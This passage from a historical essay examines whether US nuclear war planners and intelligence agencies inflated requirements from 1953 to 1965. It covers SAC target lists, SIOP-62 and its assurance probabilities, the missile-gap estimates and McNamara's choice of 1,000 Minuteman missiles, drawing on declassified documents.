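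Critics inside the government thought this was far too many. Planning to destroy the same target several times over became known as overkill, and Rosenberg (1983), in *The Origins of Overkill*, traced it back through the previous fifteen years. In his account, presidents gave broad instructions, and the officers who turned them into target lists kept adding targets and demanding near-certain destruction of the most important ones. The officers may have done this because their orders required it, or because a longer list justified a larger SAC.

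### Eisenhower's loose instructions

The president and the National Security Council set policy for nuclear war, the Joint Chiefs wrote an annual war plan with an annex on nuclear targets, and SAC and the commanders overseas used the annex to prepare their own detailed plans. According to Rosenberg's paper for the Naval Historical Center, the 1948 policy that let officers plan as they judged best stayed in force until 1956, and its replacement was no stricter.

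In October 1953, President Eisenhower declined to specify further how nuclear weapons would be used. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to know so that he could plan forces. He proposed that strikes begin with the military forces attacking the United States or its allies, then move to whatever supported them, with unrestricted attacks kept for retaliation. Eisenhower was satisfied with an existing sentence that made nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions." When he discussed war aims in 1954, he said that with so terrible a force "one simply could not be meticulous" about methods. New war aims in 1959 called for making the Soviet Union and China lose the will or ability to fight. They limited destruction only in countries that were not in the war, and only where feasible.

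Eisenhower had reasons for leaving the instructions loose. He believed that the more terrible a nuclear war looked, the less likely the Soviet Union was to start one. He also knew that limiting the weapons would help the Democrats in Congress, who were accusing his administration of falling behind in bombers and later in missiles.

Radford's request fits faithful service better than organizational self-interest, since officers who wanted room to expand would be unlikely to ask for narrower orders. But Radford was an admiral, and the Air Force would have lost the most from narrower orders, so self-interest could also explain his request.

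SAC made little use of the guidance it did receive. The Chiefs had ranked Soviet nuclear forces above other targets since 1950, but SAC planned to attack every target at about the same time, so the ranking did not shorten its target list. SAC had adopted this approach when it had few bombers and hoped to overwhelm Soviet air defenses, and it did not change course after 1955, when it had about 1,200 bombers ready for war.

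### What SAC asked for in 1956

In February 1956 the Joint Chiefs directed the Strategic Air Command (SAC) to work out what weapons it would need in 1959. SAC's reply, the *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956), contains two target lists. With no limit on weapons, SAC wanted to attack 3,400 aim points. With only 69,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or its equivalent, it could be sure of destroying 1,209.

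Nearly a third of the longer list consisted of targets that SAC could not yet assign to anyone. The list had 2,345 actual aim points, and SAC added another 1,055, some because intelligence estimates predicted new Soviet installations and others because it had not precisely located existing ones. SAC openly labeled these additions as projections. It also noted that its list fell within an intelligence estimate of 5,975 targets in 4,500 areas, but that estimate appears to have come from Air Force intelligence, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

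The target list included 1,200 cities and 1,100 airfields, according to HeraldNet's *How U.S. planned to nuke Soviet Union, China during Cold War*. SAC gave priority to the Air Power Battle, which meant destroying Soviet air power before it could do much harm. Airfields came first, but SAC also counted headquarters, fuel stores, depots, nuclear storage sites and aircraft factories as part of Soviet air power. It called the Joint Chiefs' target categories "basic and valid" and then regrouped them around the Air Power Battle. The officers seem to have believed in this priority, since they wrote in discussing fallout that winning the Air Power Battle was "paramount to all other considerations."

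SAC generally treated each airfield as a separate aim point and wanted a 90 percent probability of collapsing all above-ground structures there. It also judged that a single aircraft with a single weapon was too likely to fail against an important target. Every newly found airfield therefore added to the number of weapons SAC said it needed. The requirement could rise without anyone exaggerating, either because the Soviet Union built more airfields or because American intelligence got better at finding them.

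Some of SAC's choices also served its own interests. It planned to use missiles to support its bombers but not to replace them, as one would expect from a bomber command. But this preference made military sense too, because SAC assumed that its medium-range missiles would typically miss by two nautical miles and its bombers by 3,000 feet. SAC also asked for a 60-megaton bomb, larger than anything on the Joint Chiefs' list of permitted weapons. It left the bomb out of its calculations, as the directive required, but said it considered the bomb essential.

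The Army later criticized SAC's plan as too destructive, but its own requirements had also been large. Rosenberg found that in 1956 and 1957, Army leaders were contemplating a total of 151,000 nuclear weapons, including 104,000 for the battlefield. They expected a typical field army to use 423 in one day of intense combat.

### The search for a smaller force

In the spring of 1958, Eisenhower asked the National Security Council to analyze the minimum force needed for deterrence and retaliation, and then whether threatening military or urban targets deterred better. That November, when his adviser Gordon Gray raised the possibility of canceling the Titan missile, Eisenhower replied that "we must be selective or we will be broke," according to Gray's *Memorandum of Conversation between the President and Gray*.

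A committee under General Thomas Hickey finished the work in February 1960. According to Rosenberg, in line with the war aims of 1959, the committee concentrated on the targets the United States had to destroy to prevail in a war rather than those that would best deter one. It recommended an "optimum mix" of military and urban targets, similar to SAC's existing target list but smaller. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President Kennedy, reports that the committee thought the forces already programmed for 1963 could deliver the necessary weapons with 75 to 90 percent assurance. On February 12 Eisenhower approved the mix and a minimum assurance of 75 percent.

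The committee's study would govern SAC's work, but George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, later observed that it had followed SAC's earlier war plans rather closely. SAC's planners then followed the study. They could truthfully say that they were carrying out the president's policy, although much of that policy had started with them.

Gates next had to decide who would write the combined plan. Kent recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that the Air Force had recommended giving SAC control of the Navy's new Polaris submarines, which could fire nuclear missiles from underwater, and that the Navy and Army fiercely opposed this. Gates refused to create a single strategic command but gave the planning to SAC's commander, General Thomas Power. The draft policy in *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*, sent to the White House in August 1960, made Power an "agent of the Joint Chiefs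 of Staff". Gates wrote that the Chiefs' own staff did not have the people or equipment for the job.

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, raised his objections with Eisenhower in a two-hour meeting. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published his record of it as *Draft Memorandum for the Record*. Eisenhower thought the dispute was about procedure and should not have come to him. Burke answered that SAC would produce a completely different target list from the one the Joint Staff would write, and that if the Chiefs' organization could not write the plan, it would have great trouble checking it. Eisenhower agreed to put off a final decision until SAC had produced a plan and the services had been able to analyze and correct it.

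The commanders had little time to review the plan. Burke wrote in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* that they approved it in Omaha after a briefing by Power, without studying it and before the target list was available. Burke accepted the result because naval officers had worked on the plan and everyone expected to revise the instructions for the next one.

### The numbers in SIOP-62

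The planners began with more than 80,000 potential targets in an Air Force catalog called the Bombing Encyclopedia. They cut these to 3,729 installations they considered essential and grouped neighboring ones together, which left 1,060 aim points, about 800 of them military. The number of weapons depended on how much warning the United States had.

| | Forces on alert | All committed forces |
|---|---|---|
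| Bombers and missiles | 1,004 | 2,244 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1,685 | 3,267 |
| Explosive power, megatons | about 2,100 | more than 7,800 |

Counts of the alert force differ slightly. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes a Navy message from April 1961 that lists 1,706 weapons for 725 aim points, which forces on alert would have launched in retaliation after a surprise attack. Each aim point would have received an average of 2.4 weapons from the alert force, or 3.1 from the whole force.

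The Joint Chiefs estimated in June 1961 that the full attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. The alert force alone would cause about 80 million Soviet casualties. According to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, the planners would have assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki. Together, these weapons had about eleven times the explosive power of the bomb, of about 22 kilotons, that the United States used to devastate Nagasaki in 1945.

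SIOP-62, the 1960 plan, used about one in seven of the more than 23,000 nuclear weapons that the United States had by 1961. Many of the others were for air defense or for battlefields in Europe and Asia. Most of the weapons also existed before the plan was written, and the planners had orders to use the forces that commanders committed to it. The plan is therefore better evidence of how SAC calculated its needs than of why the United States had built so many weapons by 1960.

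### How assurance multiplies weapons

The planners used two kinds of probability. A damage criterion is the required chance of damaging a target to a given degree. Gates's draft set it at 90 percent for severe damage to Soviet nuclear forces and major control centers, and to half the industrial floor space in major urban areas. Assurance of delivery is the chance that the weapons needed to cause this damage reach the point where the aircraft or missile releases them.

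The second figure greatly affects the number of weapons. Suppose one weapon is enough to do the damage and each has the same chance *p* of arriving, whatever happens to the others. If planners send *n* weapons, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses an invented value of 0.6 for *p*, so the formula becomes 1 − 0.4ⁿ.

| Weapons sent | Chance that at least one arrives | Gain from the last weapon |
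|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0 points |
| 2 | 84.0% | 24.0 points |
| 3 | 93.6% | 9.6 points |
| 4 | 97.4% | 3.8 points |

An assurance of at least 75 percent takes two weapons per target, 90 percent takes three and 97 percent takes four. For 1,000 targets, raising the standard from 75 to 97 percent doubles the requirement from 2,000 weapons to 4,000. The extra 2,000 weapons would reduce the number of targets that escape from about 160 to about 26, so each additional target reached would take about fifteen more weapons. Burke called this the "flat part of the curve".

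The value of the extra weapons depends on the goal. If the 134 targets are airfields with bombers about to leave for American cities, an officer with orders to limit damage might think each one justified using fifteen weapons. For someone who only wanted to threaten retaliation, the first 840 targets would be more than enough.

The formula overstates the value of extra weapons when they tend to fail together. If intelligence officers have recorded the wrong location for an airfield, four bombers will miss it just as one would. The planners reduced the risk of some shared failures by assigning aircraft and missiles from different bases to the same target.

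SIOP-62 had an average assurance of 85 percent, ten points above the minimum Eisenhower had approved, according to the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). The extra ten points need not be padding, because planners can only assign whole weapons. For example, if one weapon falls short of 75 percent and two give 84 percent, planners who did no more than meet the minimum would end up very close to the actual average.

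The highest figures are harder to explain this way. Unredacted cites a Joint Chiefs' report that puts assurance at 95 percent for targets that directly threatened the continental United States, and evidence from Rosenberg that planners sought as much as 97 percent for the first 200 aim points. The planners chose those levels. Their instructions allowed this, since 75 percent was only a minimum and they were supposed to match the effort to each target's importance. But the Hickey study had covered only levels from 75 to 90 percent.

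### Faithful to excessive orders?

Eisenhower sent Kistiakowsky to Omaha in November 1960 to examine the planners' methods. Kistiakowsky found that they were following the Joint Chiefs' directives, which rested on the president's decision. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, he wrote that the plan was the best anyone could expect in the circumstances and recommended putting it into effect. But he wanted a review of the directives and the damage criteria. According to SAC's history, he thought the criteria might lead to overkill and large force requirements, and he questioned sending the follow-on forces when the alert force alone would do such extensive damage.

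This is good evidence for faithful service, because it comes from a critic who had no reason to flatter SAC. However, Kistiakowsky thought the methods were less objective than the planners claimed. They had stressed their use of computers, but he found that so many steps relied on judgment that the calculations seemed to matter very little. He expected this to do little harm while the force was so large. But if planners later used the same methods for the smaller force that might survive a surprise attack, they could produce misleading "evidence" that the United States had too few weapons.

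The planners also stretched Gates's instruction to draw up a minimum list of targets. Burke reported that they would start with a "minimum" list and add other targets they considered important, air defenses that bombers had to destroy on the way, and targets that commanders overseas wanted to hit to protect their own forces. Some of these additions were needed for the attack to work, and some came from outside SAC. Still, Burke thought the list was probably longer than necessary, and he warned that its length would largely determine the size of future forces.

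Damage limitation could have justified a very large plan. The Joint Chiefs estimated in June 1961 that even if the United States struck first, it would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet strategic attack force. An officer ordered to protect American cities would have had little reason to think he had too many weapons. Three months later, however, the Chiefs told Kennedy it was not clear that putting more weight on military targets would significantly weaken the Soviet strike on the United States. Their own estimates therefore suggested that adding weapons might not do much to limit the damage.

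The best evidence that SAC used its control of information to protect itself comes from 1961. The Navy had tested SIOP-62 in its own war game and sent the results to the planning staff. Power complained that civilian organizations had taken part and might have compromised secrets, though the Navy was confident that no secrets had escaped. He stopped his own staff's manual war games, had the information from them destroyed and asked the Joint Chiefs to have other commands stop any games that involved SAC's forces. The Chiefs excluded civilian contractors from games of current plans but let commanders keep testing the parts of the plans that concerned them.

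Power may have been sincerely worried about secrecy, since the games dealt with the weaknesses of American forces. Whatever his motive, he made it harder for outsiders to find out whether the plan needed so many weapons. He already had an unusual degree of control over the plan. Of the 186 positions on the permanent planning staff, 129 belonged to the Air Force, and in 1960 Air Force officers held every key post except deputy director. Most of these officers also worked for SAC.

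Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director from 1961 to 1963, had no doubt about SAC's motives. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) quotes his 1980 remark that overkill had raised SAC's prestige and "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". Johnson had watched the planners at work, but he was a Navy officer speaking almost twenty years later, and he was describing what he believed they thought. At the time, Burke also told Gates he was afraid that SAC would get hold of a budget nobody could reexamine (*Memorandum for the Record*).

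### The Navy's stake in a smaller plan

The Navy had a rival program to protect. Burke argued that a small force, mainly of Polaris submarines, would be enough for deterrence, an idea known as finite deterrence. The National Security Archive reports that Eisenhower's budget director heard in early 1960 that Polaris could destroy 232 targets. A long target list of airfields and missile sites strengthened the case for SAC's bombers, while a short list of cities strengthened the case for submarines, whose missiles could survive a surprise attack.

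Even Kistiakowsky's visit came about partly because of this rivalry. George Rathjens, who went with him, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986* that the Navy had instigated the trip because it feared the plan would strengthen the Air Force. But Kistiakowsky worked for the president, and his report advised putting the plan into effect, which an advocate for the Navy would hardly have done.

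The Navy's arithmetic could be right even though the Navy stood to benefit from it. In 1957 the Army, which had no submarines to promote, joined the Navy in a study showing that SAC was assigning more weapons to its targets than it needed. After SIOP-62, both services and the Atlantic and Pacific commands complained that the planners counted damage from blast but left out fire and radiation. Including those effects would have allowed planners to use fewer weapons. Burke reported that everyone except the Air Force seemed to think the assurance levels were probably too high. The critics' agreement is less persuasive because admirals headed both commands and the Army also wanted money moved from SAC to conventional forces.

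Phil Walton, a retired reserve captain who had worked with SAC's war-planning computers in the 1970s, called overkill a "stupid term" in a comment on Unredacted's article. He pointed out that fewer than half of the B-52 bombers and early missiles were on alert in 1961, so planners had to assign several to each important target. His argument is reasonable for a retaliatory strike, but weaker for the full plan, which assumed at least fourteen hours to get the rest of the force ready.

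The historian Edward Kaplan defends the Air Force more broadly in *To Kill Nations* (2015). He argues that its leaders were more reasonable and responsible than their reputation suggests, and that they built a credible deterrent while worrying about short warning times and vulnerable bases. He accepts that their reasoning also led to rigidity and overkill, so he and Rosenberg agree on a good deal. Officers could sincerely believe in destroying Soviet air power quickly and still produce a plan with far more weapons than a president would have chosen if he had worked through the details.

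### Why the excess survived

Eisenhower reportedly said that the plan frightened the devil out of him. The account is secondhand and probably comes from his naval aide, Captain Peter Aurand, who discussed the president's reaction with Burke. Eisenhower did not stop the plan, which took effect in April 1961, after he had left office. He had reserved the right to make a final decision, and his science adviser had told him where the excess lay. By then, information hidden from him can't fully explain why the excess remained, although he had only weeks left in office and no other integrated plan to use instead.

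When McNamara became secretary of defense in 1961, he doubted that the country needed such a large plan. A briefing in Omaha convinced him that revising it, or cutting the forces to the level that finite deterrence required, would be extremely difficult. He had more success limiting the stockpile. The Joint Chiefs' 1961 requirements would have roughly doubled the number of American weapons by the end of the decade. McNamara's office took over the formal statement of requirements, and the stockpile leveled off in the mid-1960s, according to Rosenberg. It had grown by about 40 percent by then, but the episode shows that a determined official could refuse a request and enforce the refusal.

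McNamara also wanted a war plan with more choices, including ways to spare cities. Power told the Chiefs that the existing guidance was good enough for the next plan. SAC doubted that the United States had enough forces to hold some back, or that reserves and communications would survive long enough to be useful. The Chiefs issued new guidance anyway in October 1961, and Power obeyed, as a loyal agent would. His staff used the guidance to produce SIOP-63, which had five main attack options.

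But the new orders did not require him to give anything up. SIOP-63 kept a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to Soviet nuclear forces, and the Chiefs allowed the planners to go higher if they had the weapons. When the plan took effect in August 1962, commanders had committed 3,419 weapons to it, slightly more than to SIOP-62. The planners changed the size and height of many explosions but still exceeded the Chiefs' fallout limits at some places outside the target countries. The Chiefs knew this when they approved the plan, and asked the staff to keep trying to meet the limits.

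A Joint Staff review from June 1964 shows that the standards had changed little. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) describes the guidance for SIOP-64, which kept 90 percent as the usual damage expectancy and set 95 percent for the most important nuclear targets. These figures combined the chance that a weapon would arrive with the chance that it would then destroy its target. If a weapon has a 60 percent chance of arriving and a 90 percent chance of destroying the target once it does, its overall chance is 54 percent. Three such weapons are just enough to reach 90 percent, but reaching 95 percent takes four, a third more for each of those targets. At the same time, intelligence was finding more Soviet nuclear installations, and each one increased the number of weapons required.

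The Joint Staff noted that such high figures might not be an economical use of weapons and recommended more specific instructions. McNamara, who could have supplied them, later said that he and the president could have improvised a smaller attack in a crisis, but he conceded that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives." The number of targets on the list fell sharply only after a review at the end of the Cold War.

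In the 1964 review, planners also could have used a demanding goal to ask for many more weapons. They were considering how to destroy China as a "viable" society. Killing 30 percent of its population would have taken what they called an "exorbitant weight of effort", because 84 percent of Chinese people lived in the countryside. The Joint Staff instead suggested lowering the goal from destroying 50 Chinese cities to 30, and from 70 percent of industrial floor space to half. But the officers who suggested this worked for the Joint Chiefs in Washington and were not responsible for SAC's budget.

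## The missile gap and the size of the Minuteman force, 1957–1964

SAC's war planners needed to know how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union had, because each one threatened American bomber bases and each launch site was another target. After 1957, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of ICBMs by the early 1960s. In September 1961 they cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. President Kennedy still went ahead with a plan for about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the Air Force's new ICBM, up from Eisenhower's last goal of 540.

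### How the estimates rose

The Soviet Union tested its first ICBM in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik that October. On November 12, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 with a crash program, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode. A month later the agencies moved both dates forward by about eighteen months. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), which includes a 1968 review by the analyst Howard Stoertz, calls this December estimate the greatest overestimate of all. The United States expected to have only 24 of its first ICBMs ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The projected Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

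No agency had solid evidence for the figure of 500. Kaplan traces it to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to attack a wide range of American targets, and American targeting studies suggested that this would take about 500 bombers. CIA economists then worked out from the tail numbers on Soviet aircraft that a Moscow factory was building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force believed. When the bombers did not appear, the estimators kept the figure of 500 but applied it to missiles. The CIA's analysts accepted the assumption about Soviet aims as readily as the Air Force did, so the missile gap began largely as a shared error.

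Soviet testing soon slowed, and by the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, told Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, that Dulles's staff were hiding other tests from him. Lanphier came with Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who was preparing to run for president. A committee under an Air Force colonel searched for these other tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources in Air Force intelligence had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

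By late 1959 the CIA no longer believed in a Soviet crash program to build ICBMs. Analysts had also learned how much equipment and training an ICBM base required, so they began to count missiles on launchers instead of missiles built. Secretary of Defense Gates told Congress in January 1960 that there was no missile gap because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. Stoertz recalled Symington responding that someone had cooked the intelligence books to balance the budget books. Eisenhower's administration, which wanted to hold down spending, was therefore also suspected of self-interest.

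### The agencies' numbers

The agencies disagreed openly from February 1960 on. The figures below are numbers of Soviet ICBM launchers. Most come from an internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprint. The August 1960 figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and from a CIA memorandum of May 1961, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*.

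| Estimate issued | Forecast for | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of majority range | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | low end of majority range | 38 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of majority range | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
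| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1962 | 100–200 | 300 | 50–100 | 38 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |

The estimate of September 21, 1961, put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at only 10 to 25 and projected little growth in the following months. By then, American spy satellites had photographed much of the area where the missiles might have been and found hardly any. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, had reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely. Stoertz's review concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to field only a few and wait for a better missile.

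### Did the estimates follow the budgets?

The agencies had different stakes in the estimates of Soviet missile strength. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so a small Soviet force suited them better. The CIA had no missiles to buy. If these interests shaped the estimates, the Air Force should have given the highest numbers, the Army and Navy the lowest, and the CIA something in between, as happened in August 1960 and June 1961. Parkinson and Potter observe that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

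But every agency's estimate was too high. The CIA's figure of 150 launchers for mid-1961 was nearly forty times the actual number, and even the Army and Navy's 50 was more than ten times the actual number. Budgetary self-interest also explains the State Department's estimates poorly. The department had no weapons program to protect, yet its intelligence director placed the Soviet program between the CIA's figure and the Air Force's in August 1960, and he was again above the majority in June 1961.

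The better record of the Army and Navy does not show that they were disinterested either. According to Kaplan, Navy intelligence's estimates of Soviet fissionable material had for years been only about a fifth of other agencies' estimates, because its chief doubted that the Russians could repeat what American scientists had done. British intelligence may be a fairer comparison, since it had no stake in the American budget. It made lower and more accurate ICBM estimates from much the same raw information, though it did poorly on shorter-range Soviet missiles.

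The services also gave reasons for their numbers. The Army's intelligence chief argued that the failure to find launch sites was evidence that few existed. His Air Force counterpart argued that Soviet leaders would not be content with deterrence and would want enough missiles to force their will on the United States or destroy it as a world power.

Stoertz knew some of these officers fairly well and thought most of them were sincere. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he says that SAC officers believed as professionals that it made sense for a big country to build a large intercontinental force, and expected Soviet planners to agree. This resembles Donnithorne's idea that each service sees policy through its own culture. However, Soviet officers do not seem to have thought like SAC. An estimate from late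 1961, reprinted by Garthoff in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, found their high-level discussions "remarkably deficient" in analysis of first strikes and counterforce.

In August 1960 the Air Force's intelligence chief called the program that would lead to 700 launchers by mid-1963 the most likely one. Because the Air Force did not present its figures as a worst case, honest worst-case planning does not explain them. The Air Force either believed its number or overstated it.

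Some of the Air Force's behavior suggests that it overstated the missile threat. Air Force intelligence kept a list of suspected launch sites to itself, and briefed the government's top intelligence board without giving the supporting data to the interagency committee on missiles. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to ask for the briefing in writing. A working group then examined about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. An account released by the Department of Defense lists an Air Force major among the group's members, so the Air Force at least helped check its own claims.

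Kaplan notes that the Air Force responded to the danger by dispersing its bombers and keeping some in the air, which helped to justify more bombers and earlier replacements, but resisted putting them in hardened shelters. Officers said that shelters might cost $10 billion or more and might not protect the aircraft from radiation. Kaplan thinks the real reason was that shelters would have weakened the case for the other programs. His inference is plausible, although the officers' objections were reasonable.

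Air Force and SAC intelligence officers continued to dissent after September 1961, arguing that a launch site could look like anything and that hundreds might still be hidden. By then analysts had found that the operational sites closely resembled the test range, as one would expect given the bulky equipment they needed. Stoertz defended the officers' sincerity but thought the Air Force had held on to its original estimate for too long.

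The Air Force's estimates misled some people more than others. Eisenhower had asked his staff secretary to find out why the Soviet bombers predicted earlier had never appeared, and the answer made him skeptical of the missile estimates. Most Senate Democrats heard only the Air Force's estimates and did not know how sharply the agencies disagreed. After 1958, RAND's strategists also got their estimates only from the Air Force. They tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought these numbers were low enough to favor the other side of the argument, because they did not know that some agencies predicted 50.

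### When the estimates ran too low

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that American bombers were vulnerable, attacked the belief that the United States always exaggerated Soviet strength. He compared the forecasts that secretaries of defense had given Congress since the early 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that most had been too low. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005) gives the example of a mid-1960s CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have no more than 400 to 700 ICBMs by 1970, when it actually had 1,440.

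If a desire for bigger budgets had driven American estimates, they should have stayed too high in the 1960s, because the services wanted new weapons as much then as in the 1950s. Wohlstetter's finding is therefore good evidence that the intelligence agencies as a whole did not inflate the threat for money. It is weaker evidence about the Air Force, because he used forecasts that civilian leaders had chosen to present, and McNamara was by then trying to limit the missile force. Air Force intelligence continued to dissent, and in 1964 the CIA's director, John McCone, told McNamara that it had consistently estimated Soviet strength to be greater than the other agencies did.

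In June 1961 the Air Force forecast 1,450 Soviet launchers by mid-1966. This was far too many for 1966 but almost exactly right for 1970. An organization that always makes high forecasts will sometimes be right, so the accuracy of its forecasts does not prove whether it was honest or greedy.

### From 540 to 1,000

Eisenhower's last plan called for 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. The Air Force wanted many more, and General Power of SAC reportedly wanted as many as 10,000. Soon after taking office, McNamara apparently told reporters that the missile gap was unlikely to appear. On February 20, 1961, he still recommended another $2 billion for defense. He sped up the Navy's Polaris submarine program, because the submarines were harder to destroy, and proposed doubling Minuteman production capacity so that he could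 order more missiles later.

McNamara made his main recommendation in September, about when the official estimate of Soviet launchers fell sharply. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, he proposed 900 Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and 100 mobile ones by mid-1967. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 mobile. McNamara knew that the Soviet force was small; he put it at 25 to 50 launchers, somewhat above the new estimate, and described the Soviet program as deliberate.

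McNamara's plan for 1,000 Minuteman missiles was a less abrupt increase from Eisenhower's 540 than it looks. McNamara's schedule had 600 in place by mid-1964, only 60 more than Eisenhower's goal for the same date. The other 400 would come in later years, which Eisenhower's goal did not cover.

McNamara also recorded what each service wanted to buy in the 1963 budget:

| Missiles to buy | Air Force | Navy | Army | Joint Chiefs together | McNamara |
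|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman in silos | 600 | at most 100 | at most 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Mobile Minuteman | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Polaris | 0 | 160 | 96 | 128 | 96 |

The Air Force asked for six times as many silo-based missiles as the Navy would accept and for no new Polaris missiles. The Navy asked for more Polaris missiles than anyone else. The Army, which had neither weapon, agreed with McNamara on how many of each to buy. These requests are stronger evidence of service interest than the intelligence dispute, because the services were all looking at the same American forces and did not have to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The Chiefs' joint figure for Polaris was exactly halfway between the Navy's and the Army's, which suggests that they bargained over the number rather than calculated it.

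Even so, the larger force would have done some things better. McNamara's staff calculated the expected percentage of Soviet targets that each force would destroy in mid-1967, after absorbing a Soviet attack. Each force included bombers and submarines as well as Minuteman.

| Soviet targets | McNamara's force, median case | Services' force, median case | McNamara's force, pessimistic case | Services' force, pessimistic case |
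|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban industry | 79% | 79% | 68% | 68% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Unprotected ICBM sites | 82% | 97% | 43% | 97% |
| Hardened ICBM sites | 7% | 25% | 1% | 5% |

McNamara concluded that the services' extra weapons would destroy very little more and were not worth their cost of about $10 billion over five years. The table fully supports him on cities and, in the median case, mostly supports him on bomber bases. But in the pessimistic case, which McNamara considered improbable, the services' force would destroy more than twice as many of the unprotected missile sites as the smaller force. An officer with orders to limit damage and plan for bad luck could honestly have asked for the larger force, though it would still have left almost all the hardened missiles intact.

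Some of Kennedy's advisers thought even McNamara's program was too big. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Taylor told him that the services considered the strategic program too small and that "a number of your staff" considered it too large. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, and the Bureau of the Budget urged cuts in the missile program without success. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the staff argued that 450 missiles would do the same job as McNamara's 950. When Kennedy asked McNamara about this, he reportedly said that the staff were right, but that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting "murdered". The story is secondhand, and McNamara did not give this reason in his written case.

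Kennedy's budget largely followed McNamara's advice, but the total was not final. A memorandum written after July 1963 and published by the National Security Archive would have raised the planned force to 1,200 missiles, so that officials could review the intelligence a year later without interrupting construction. In late 1964, under President Johnson, McNamara settled on 1,000. His draft memorandum of November 1965, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, kept the force at that "previously approved level".

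### Strategy, the Air Force and Congress

McNamara rejected minimum deterrence and wanted a large force because he also sought a counterforce option and a way to deter attacks on American allies. His target list for 1967 contained between 1,350 and 2,200 aim points, of which only 200 were urban or industrial. The Polaris submarines alone would carry 656 missiles by then, about two-thirds of them at sea or on station.

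The goal does not explain why he chose 1,000. Most of the uncertainty in his list came from hardened Soviet missile sites, which he estimated at 400 to 1,100. He had no evidence that the Soviet Union was hardening its missiles, though he thought it a logical next step. He also wanted to keep the United States from being badly outnumbered. In mid-1964 the United States would have about 850 ICBMs of all types, as many as the Soviet Union would have if the Air Force's forecast was right. The Soviet Union actually had 91 a year earlier.

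McNamara's argument against the Air Force could have justified a smaller program than his own. He was building enough capacity to produce more than 60 Minuteman missiles a month, and a new missile would take about 26 months from order to deployment. He was confident that the United States would detect a large Soviet buildup in time to respond. If he was right, he could have ordered fewer missiles in 1961 and waited to see what the Soviet Union built.

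The Air Force's pressure is harder to measure. It asked for 2,600 missiles and got 1,000, and it could not have hidden the size of the Soviet force from McNamara, who had the CIA's figures. Its chief of staff, General Curtis LeMay, did not defy him. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, LeMay noted that the Chiefs had agreed on what to buy in 1963, but he wanted money for parts that took a long time to make, to keep the higher goals within reach. He also reported that the Chiefs wanted certain sections kept in the Defense Department and not sent to the president. McNamara's comparison of the rival forces reached the White House later that month, whatever the Chiefs wanted to hold back.

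Open argument sometimes changed McNamara's plans. When the Chiefs complained on September 11 about the retirement of older bombers, he added five wings of those bombers to his plan. The Air Force's request for 2,600 missiles may also have made 1,000 look moderate, although the documents don't show how much lower McNamara would have gone without it.

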